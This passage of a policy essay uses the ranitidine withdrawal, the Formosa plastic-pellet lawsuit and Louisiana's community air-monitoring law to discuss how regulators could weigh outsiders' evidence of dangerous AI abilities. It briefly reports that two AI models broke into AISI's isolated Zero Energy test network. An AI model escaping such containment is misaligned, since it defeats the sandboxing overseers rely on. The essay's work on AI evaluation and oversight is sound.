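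For a regulator, nine extra cancers per 100,000 patients, or 90 per million, are worth preventing if another medicine works as well. A court considering one patient has to decide whether ranitidine caused that patient's cancer. Only nine of the 2,009 people with cancer would have it because of the drug, so the chance would be about 0.4%, and a civil court normally requires more than 50%. Studies would also struggle to distinguish 2,009 cases from 2,000, which helps to explain why the plaintiffs could not prove even general causation.

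On the same assumptions, the drug would have to cause more than 2,000 extra cancers to be the more likely explanation for a patient's illness. That would take about 192,000 nanograms a day, more than 200 times the FDA's highest measurement. Valisure's figure of three million nanograms would have been more than enough. The error in Valisure's method therefore mattered a great deal in court but little to the withdrawal, which the FDA could justify with its own much lower figures.

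The withdrawal and the rulings are therefore consistent. The FDA was deciding whether people should keep taking a drug whose contamination nobody could control, while the judges were deciding whether the drug had made particular people ill. Similarly, an AI company that restricted a model after a hobbyist's report would not be admitting that the model had helped a criminal, and the restriction would not be shown to be a mistake if a court refused to hold the company liable for an attack.

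The Delaware decision also contains a warning for anyone reporting a dangerous AI ability. Everyone in the ranitidine cases agreed that enough NDMA is dangerous, but they disputed how much the tablets contained. Someone who demonstrates an AI ability on a test network likewise needs evidence of how well it would work on real ones, and an expert's confidence is not enough.

### What Valisure stood to gain

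Valisure was an outsider, but it had a financial interest in the matter. It sold medicines that it had tested, so public worry about untested ones was good for its business. Its petition asked the FDA to require independent chemical testing of medicines, the kind of work its laboratory did. It also filed a *qui tam* lawsuit against GSK, in which a private party sues on the government's behalf and may keep a share of the money recovered. In 2024, GSK agreed in principle to pay $70 million to resolve that suit, again without admitting liability.

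Ranitidine also cost Valisure money, at least at first, because it stopped selling the drug and did not expect a refund for its stock. But a financial interest can influence how a company presents its results even before it becomes profitable. Valisure described 130 °C as "modest" heating and put the three-million figure on the first page and the body-temperature results on the seventh.

The manufacturers had larger interests on the other side, and their reassuring evidence had weaknesses too. In 1987, scientists at Glaxo, GSK's predecessor, published a study that found no significant increase in chemicals related to NDMA in the stomachs of patients taking ranitidine. But they had measured only samples that contained no ranitidine, because the drug could produce falsely high readings. The precaution was sensible, and the scientists acknowledged that it made their conclusions less certain.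 Valisure pointed out that it also meant they had little chance of detecting NDMA formed from ranitidine.

The FDA dealt with these interests by measuring the NDMA in tablets itself. Valisure's motives could not affect those measurements, so the FDA did not need to decide whether Valisure was honest. A regulator can treat a hobbyist who sells security software the same way if it can run the test itself. Motives matter more when the regulator can't, as with private biological evidence or a long test that is too expensive to repeat.

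An outsider's interests can also change after the first report. Before the plaintiffs hired him, Najafi found roughly as much NDMA in ranitidine as the FDA did. After they hired him, his results rose more than tenfold, according to Rosenberg. This does not prove that he changed his methods to please his clients, but it is a good reason for a regulator to ask who paid for each test, instead of asking only once whether the tester is independent.

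## Pollution: volunteers' samples in Texas and Louisiana

The FDA could check Valisure's claims about ranitidine by measuring tablets in its own laboratory. Environmental agencies often can't check claims later, because a discharge can wash away or a plume drift off before an inspector arrives. People who live nearby are more likely to catch the pollution, and some American pollution laws let them take their evidence to court. In Texas, a federal judge relied heavily on volunteers' samples when he found that a plastics company had broken the law on hundreds of days. Louisiana's legislature instead restricted how anyone may use residents' air measurements.

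### Thirty containers of plastic

Formosa Plastics makes plastic pellets and PVC powder at Point Comfort, on the Texas coast. Its permit allowed it to release treated wastewater and stormwater into Lavaca Bay and Cox Creek, but no floating solids "in other than trace amounts". Diane Wilson, who made her living from shrimp, and the group San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper set out to prove that the plant was releasing far more.

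The volunteers patrolled the water and shores, picked up plastic, and took photographs and videos. They stored the plastic in zip-lock bags and quart-sized bottles labeled with dates, times and locations, according to Texas RioGrande Legal Aid, whose lawyers worked on the case. Judge Kenneth Hoyt's ruling, *Memorandum and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, 2019), records 2,428 samples in 30 containers. It counts 1,626 samples from Lavaca Bay, which the volunteers took on 582 days, about half the days between 31 January 2016 and 12 March 2019.

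The ruling does not describe a formal chain of custody (a record of everyone who handled each sample). That could have been a serious gap if Formosa had claimed that the pellets came from somewhere else. But nobody disputed that plastic was escaping from the plant, so the labels were enough. For an AI test, the developer's server records could often settle whether a hobbyist's logs of a session are accurate.

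The volunteers also benefited from a simple standard. The state regulator, the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), checked compliance by looking at the water and photographing any plastic. Anyone with a camera could do the same, so no one could object that the volunteers had used an inferior instrument.

Other evidence supported the volunteers' samples. TCEQ inspectors found plastic on several visits, some of which followed residents' complaints. In 2018 they took samples inside the plant and in the bay, and a laboratory found that the white powder in both was probably the same material. Formosa's own audits recorded plastic leaving the production areas, and the company's cleanup contractor collected large amounts of it. Jeremy Conkle, a Texas A&M scientist who testified for the volunteers, watched them take samples, collected his own and tested pellets in his laboratory. Hoyt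 rejected Formosa's objections to Conkle's testimony under the federal rules on expert evidence.

### What Formosa argued

Under the Clean Water Act, private citizens can sue a polluter after giving 60 days' notice to the company, the state and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Neither the state nor the EPA had taken Formosa to court when Wilson and Waterkeeper sued in July 2017. The company mostly argued about what the permit meant and who could enforce it.

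| Formosa's argument | Hoyt's answer |
|---|---|
| The permit did not define "trace amounts", so the limit was ambiguous | Formosa had accepted the term in earlier proceedings, and a trace is a barely discernible quantity |
| A calculation based on its mercury limit allowed thousands of pellets a day | No expert evidence supported the method, and TCEQ disagreed with it |
| Its equipment and best efforts put it in compliance | The permit limited what came out of the pipes, however hard the company tried |
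| A January 2019 agreement with TCEQ had already resolved the case | That agreement covered only six events in April and May 2017 |
| The plaintiffs had suffered no injury that entitled them to sue | The plastic had harmed their livelihoods and their enjoyment of the water |

Formosa's calculation would have let three of its outfalls release a total of about 28,000 pellets a day. Its plant manager had not offered this calculation or questioned what "trace amounts" meant when responding to a TCEQ finding in June 2016. OpenAI and the Midas Project similarly disagreed about the wording of a safety policy. In such disputes, a regulator should check how the company interpreted the rule before anyone accused it of a violation.

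Hoyt ruled against Formosa in June 2019. The company's engineering expert had testified that it was complying, but Hoyt answered that "Formosa cannot be in compliance simply by saying so." He found violations on 736 days at the outfall into Lavaca Bay and on 1,149 days at the other outfalls. The second figure is the total number of days from 31 January 2016 to 24 March 2019, which suggests he treated those discharges as continuous. He also found that Formosa had never reported a discharge of floating solids to TCEQ, although its permit required it to.

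TCEQ's penalty for the six events in its own agreement was $121,875. Hoyt took this as a sign that the agency was struggling to make Formosa obey its permit, or unable to. If nobody but the state could have sued, the volunteers' samples might have led to little more than that penalty. Outsiders are in roughly that position under California's SB 53, since only the Attorney General can sue a company for breaking its safety framework.

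### A settlement that kept volunteers involved

Formosa settled in October 2019, before Hoyt had decided on a penalty. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Final Consent Decree* (2019) required the company to pay $50 million over five years into a trust for local environmental projects. The largest share, $20 million, was for a fishing cooperative, and $1 million went to Nurdle Patrol, a university programme that documents plastic on the Gulf shore. Formosa also had to clean up old plastic, redesign its drainage and stop discharging plastic altogether, a requirement that is much harder to dispute than a limit of "trace amounts".

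The decree requires Formosa to pay for a monitor. The two sides had to agree on a candidate or let the court decide. The monitor inspects the outfalls at least twice a week, on days that neither side knows in advance, and checks a sampling device that the plaintiffs' engineer designed. Formosa pays into the trust for each discharge. The payment started at $10,000 in 2019 and rose by $5,000 a year to $30,000 in 2023. Since 2024 it has been the maximum penalty under federal rules. The bay and the creek count separately, so plastic in both on one day doubles the payment.

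Wilson, Waterkeeper or any "concerned citizens" may also send the monitor evidence of plastic in or beside Cox Creek. If the monitor decides that the evidence shows a new discharge, Formosa must pay as if the monitor had found it. This spares the sender from having to persuade a judge and protects Formosa from paying for unverified claims. AI developers could similarly agree in advance to accept a set consequence if an independent tester confirms evidence sent in by outsiders.

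By November 2024, Formosa had committed more than 700 violations and paid over $23 million for them, according to Waterkeeper's records in The New Lede's *Outcry over Texas plastics plant points to broader industry issues* (2024). More than 140 of those violations came in 2024. The company had tried to pause the cleanup, but the judge refused in March 2022 (Law360's *San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper et al v. Formosa Plastics Corp*).

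State enforcement was far weaker. Jouppi, Morris and colleagues (2026) found in *'Satisfactory Performer'* that TCEQ has cited Formosa for 587 environmental violations of all kinds since 2010 but fined it for only 71, a total of about $1.4 million. They calculate that the fines equal less than three hours of the parent company's sales. By the same measure, the $23 million paid under the decree is about two days' sales, which may help explain why even those payments had not stopped the plastic.

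*He Sacrificed Everything to Stop Industrial Water Pollution* (Baddour, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the state regulator did not intend to enforce the ban on plastic discharges that the activists had won. Ronnie Hamrick, one of the volunteers who testified in 2019, was still searching the shore for plastic that September. The volunteers had proved their case as thoroughly as outsiders could hope to, but good evidence is not enough when an agency doesn't want to act on it.

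### Louisiana's limits on community air data

Air pollution is harder for volunteers to prove because most of it is invisible and they need instruments to measure it. Official monitors leave large gaps. Alexander (2026) found in *Louisiana communities are left in the dark on toxic air* that ten of the state's 25 biggest industrial air polluters had no public monitor within five miles. The state monitor closest to a Dow plant that releases ethylene oxide, which causes cancer, was about eight miles away and measured only ozone.

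Community groups had begun to fill these gaps with cheap sensors and air samples. In May 2024, the Louisiana Legislature responded with the *Louisiana Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act* (CAMRA). It requires community groups that want to allege a violation to use EPA-approved monitoring methods. An accredited laboratory must analyse the results, or the group must certify the quality of its methods or equipment. Groups may not use proprietary equipment, and they must explain the limits and uncertainties of any data they release.

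Data that meets all these conditions is still "insufficient" by itself to show that a factory or other fixed source has broken a rule. Data that doesn't meet them is even less useful to the state's Department of Environmental Quality.

| Source of the data | May the department use it to review air quality? | Can it support a penalty? | Can it prove a violation alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Community monitoring that meets the standards | Yes | Yes | No |
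| Community monitoring that does not | Unclear | No | No |
| A company's monitoring of its own plant | Other rules apply | Other rules apply | Other rules apply |

The "unclear" entry matters most for residents with cheap sensors. The law bars the department from using their data "in support of" a penalty or an enforcement case. If a sensor showed a spike beside a factory every Tuesday night, the department could send an inspector with an approved instrument the following Tuesday. But the factory might argue that any fine depended on the sensor data, so a cautious official might not investigate. The law would do less harm if it expressly allowed any data to prompt an inspection.

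The law defines community monitoring by who does the measuring, regardless of how well they do it. The definition covers "entities" that use public or private funds but excludes companies that monitor their own plants. Read literally, it could include a university's mobile laboratory. According to Brook's report for the Associated Press, the groups that later sued complained that the law presumes their data, but not industry's, is inaccurate.

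### The case for the law, and the lawsuit against it

The law's stated purpose is to give the public accurate information. Chemical and manufacturing groups argue that uncalibrated monitors can produce unreliable data, according to Business Report's *Louisiana restricts the use of community air data as federal monitoring declines*. This concern is reasonable. The federal limit for fine particles, tiny specks in smoke and exhaust, is 35 micrograms per cubic metre averaged over a day. If the true level were 28 and a sensor read 40% too high, it would show about 39, and a company could be fined on that reading even though the air met the limit. Approved methods also make results comparable, because the state and a company's neighbours would measure its pollution the same way.

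But approved equipment costs far more than most community groups can afford. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Their Combined Motion for Summary Judgment* (Bookbinder, Harrod and colleagues, 2025), a brief against the law, cites the department's own estimate that one regulatory monitoring site costs $791,000 to set up and $150,000 to $200,000 a year to run, or about $1.5 million to $1.8 million over five years. A group measuring only one pollutant might need less, but still much more than the price of a cheap sensor.

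The plaintiffs' other main objection concerns free speech. Under their reading, a group that posts on its website that a factory is breaking pollution limits could face a penalty of up to $32,500 a day, plus $1 million if it acted intentionally. A group that used the same sensor and reported clean air would escape the strictest requirements because it would not be making an allegation. The Environmental Law Institute's *Louisiana's Law Targets Community Air Monitoring* also warns that the law could be read to cover public statements as well as claims in court. Kimbrelle Kyereh, who lived a few hundred feet from chemical storage tanks, stopped taking air samples after the law passed. "I shut my mouth like they wanted me to," she told Alexander.

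Six community groups sued state officials in May 2025. Public Citizen's *Rise St. James v. Burdette*, a page by some of their lawyers, explains that the groups also believe the law conflicts with the federal Clean Air Act and with programmes that encourage air sensor use. The federal EPA has lent sensors to groups in Louisiana and paid for others, so it was helping residents collect data that state law had made risky to use.

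The state replied that CAMRA only governs how its environmental department uses data in its own enforcement cases, and leaves groups free to collect and publish data. However, the law also bars "any person" who alleges a violation from using non-compliant data, which is hard to reconcile with the state's account. In October 2025 the state argued in another brief that it may decide what evidence is admissible in enforcement proceedings (Bloomberg Law's *Louisiana Defends Law Limiting Community Air Pollution Monitors* (2025)). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. Kentucky and Ohio have adopted similar restrictions, and proposals in West Virginia have failed.

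AAPS, an association that promotes public participation in science, calls the law bad policy in its *Position statement on Louisiana Community Air Monitoring Reliability Act* (2024) and recommends partnerships between agencies, universities and community groups. A partnership could address the accuracy problem, because an agency that already owns a good monitor can let volunteers test their sensors beside it.

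### How the EPA matches evidence to its use

The EPA expects more care with data when the consequences of using it are more serious. Its *Handbook for Citizen Science Quality Assurance and Documentation* (2019) recommends the least quality assurance for projects that aim to inform the public, more for scientific research and the most for data meant for legal or policy action. Groups that collect environmental data with EPA funding normally write a quality assurance project plan first. The plan states the question, the method, how much error is acceptable, how the group will check its instruments and who will handle the samples.

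For example, a school can use two cheap sensors to find out whether the air is worse at the front gate or in the playground, provided the sensors agree when placed side by side. If both read 40% too high, the comparison still works. A group trying to prove that a factory exceeded a legal limit needs the true level, so the same error could ruin its case. CAMRA also distinguishes data by purpose, but it sets a single high standard for every allegation, whether made in a letter to a regulator or in a lawsuit.

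The EPA issued the second part of its approach, the credible-evidence rule, in 1997 under the Clean Air Act. Emission standards usually specify an official test, such as measuring the gases in a chimney, and companies had argued that only this test could prove a violation. The rule allows the use, "including the exclusive use, of any credible evidence or information" relevant to whether a factory would have passed the official test. Suppose a factory passes its test in June, but its temperature records show that in October its incinerator ran too cool to destroy toxic fumes. Those records could prove a violation even though nobody ran the test that month.

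The rule does not make every measurement convincing. A resident's sensor records the air at a fence, where fumes from several factories may mix, while an emission limit applies to what leaves one chimney. The resident would need wind records or other evidence to link the reading to that chimney. This difficulty is the best argument for Louisiana's provision that community data alone cannot prove a violation. But the provision applies however strong the data is, even if only one factory for miles around uses the chemical. The EPA's rule also bars states' air-quality plans from excluding credible evidence. Louisiana's provision is hard to reconcile with that requirement, although a court might treat a separate state law differently from a plan.

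### Correcting a cheap sensor

The EPA has also worked on making cheap sensors more accurate. Three of its scientists, Barkjohn, Gantt and Clements (2021), studied a popular brand in *Development and application of a United States-wide correction for PM2.5 data collected with the PurpleAir sensor*. They compared sensors with official monitors at the same sites in 16 states, using almost 12,000 daily averages for fine particles. The sensors typically read about 40% too high, and humidity affected the error. Because the error was fairly consistent, a short formula removed much of it:

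Corrected level = 0.524 × sensor reading − 0.0862 × relative humidity + 5.75

If a sensor reads 60 micrograms per cubic metre when the humidity is 50%, the corrected level is about 33, just under the daily limit instead of far above it. Across the whole data set, the correction cut the root mean square error, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large mistakes, from 8 to 3 micrograms. The average true level was 9.

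An error of 3 is small enough for a public map of wildfire smoke, one of the EPA's uses for the formula, but too large to show whether a day with a reading of 33 was above the limit of 35. An error of the usual size could not, however, produce a corrected reading of 90 on a day below the limit. A reading's distance from the limit can therefore matter more than the instrument's price.

The sensors largely miss coarse dust, so the correction, which is based on ordinary city air and smoke, can fail in a dust storm. It also does not help people worried about ethylene oxide, which these sensors do not detect.

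### What calibration would mean for AI tests

Some evidence about AI is more like Wilson's pellets than a sensor reading. If a model retrieves a secret string from an isolated network, the regulator needs to know where the string came from and whether a person helped, but has no reading to correct. Calibration is more useful for scores, success rates and tests where the tester judges whether the model succeeded.

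A regulator could calibrate a hobbyist's test by asking the hobbyist to run the same scaffold on reference tasks for which a trusted laboratory already has results. Some should be tasks the model is known to solve, to show how often the hobbyist's test misses a real ability. Others should be unsolvable, to show how often it reports a false success. Tasks meant to be unsolvable can turn out to have a solution. AISI built its Zero Energy network with no intentional way in, but two models broke in. It would be safer to leave out of the network the secret string that the model is asked to find, so that any claim to have found it must be false.

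The false successes matter more than one might expect. With the 80% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate assumed earlier, the hobbyist's report had about a 30% chance of being true. If calibration showed that the hobbyist's test detects only 60% of real abilities but gives false alarms just 2% of the time, a positive report would have about a 61% chance of being true. A regulator would need about 150 attempts on unsolvable tasks, without one false success, to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate was no higher than 2%. A computer could run and score most of those attempts.

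Calibration would be less exact for AI than for air pollution. The EPA's formula works because thousands of sensors of one design make similar errors. Hobbyists use different scaffolds, and the same scaffold may affect a new model quite differently. If a hobbyist's scaffold solved 30% of the reference tasks and AISI's solved 60%, a regulator should treat the hobbyist's other scores as lower bounds rather than double them. AISI's own scores may also be too low. Regulators would have to replace the reference tasks regularly to keep them out of training data.

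Louisiana chose instead to exclude evidence by type of instrument. That rule is easy to apply and predictable, and it protects companies from bad measurements. Under an equivalent rule for AI, regulators would consider only results from approved evaluators or official tests. They would discard strong results along with weak ones, and the rule would do the most harm where official testers had not looked.

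Hoyt's approach, admitting the evidence and arguing over its weight, can deal with almost any kind of finding. But it took 23 months from lawsuit to ruling, with a trial and several experts. An AI company might replace its model several times in that period. Calibration takes work at the start, but once a regulator has measured the errors of a common scaffold, it can much more quickly assess the next hundred reports from people who use it. Someone would still need to examine evidence from hobbyists with unusual methods case by case, and those hobbyists are the most likely to find an ability that the standard tests have missed.
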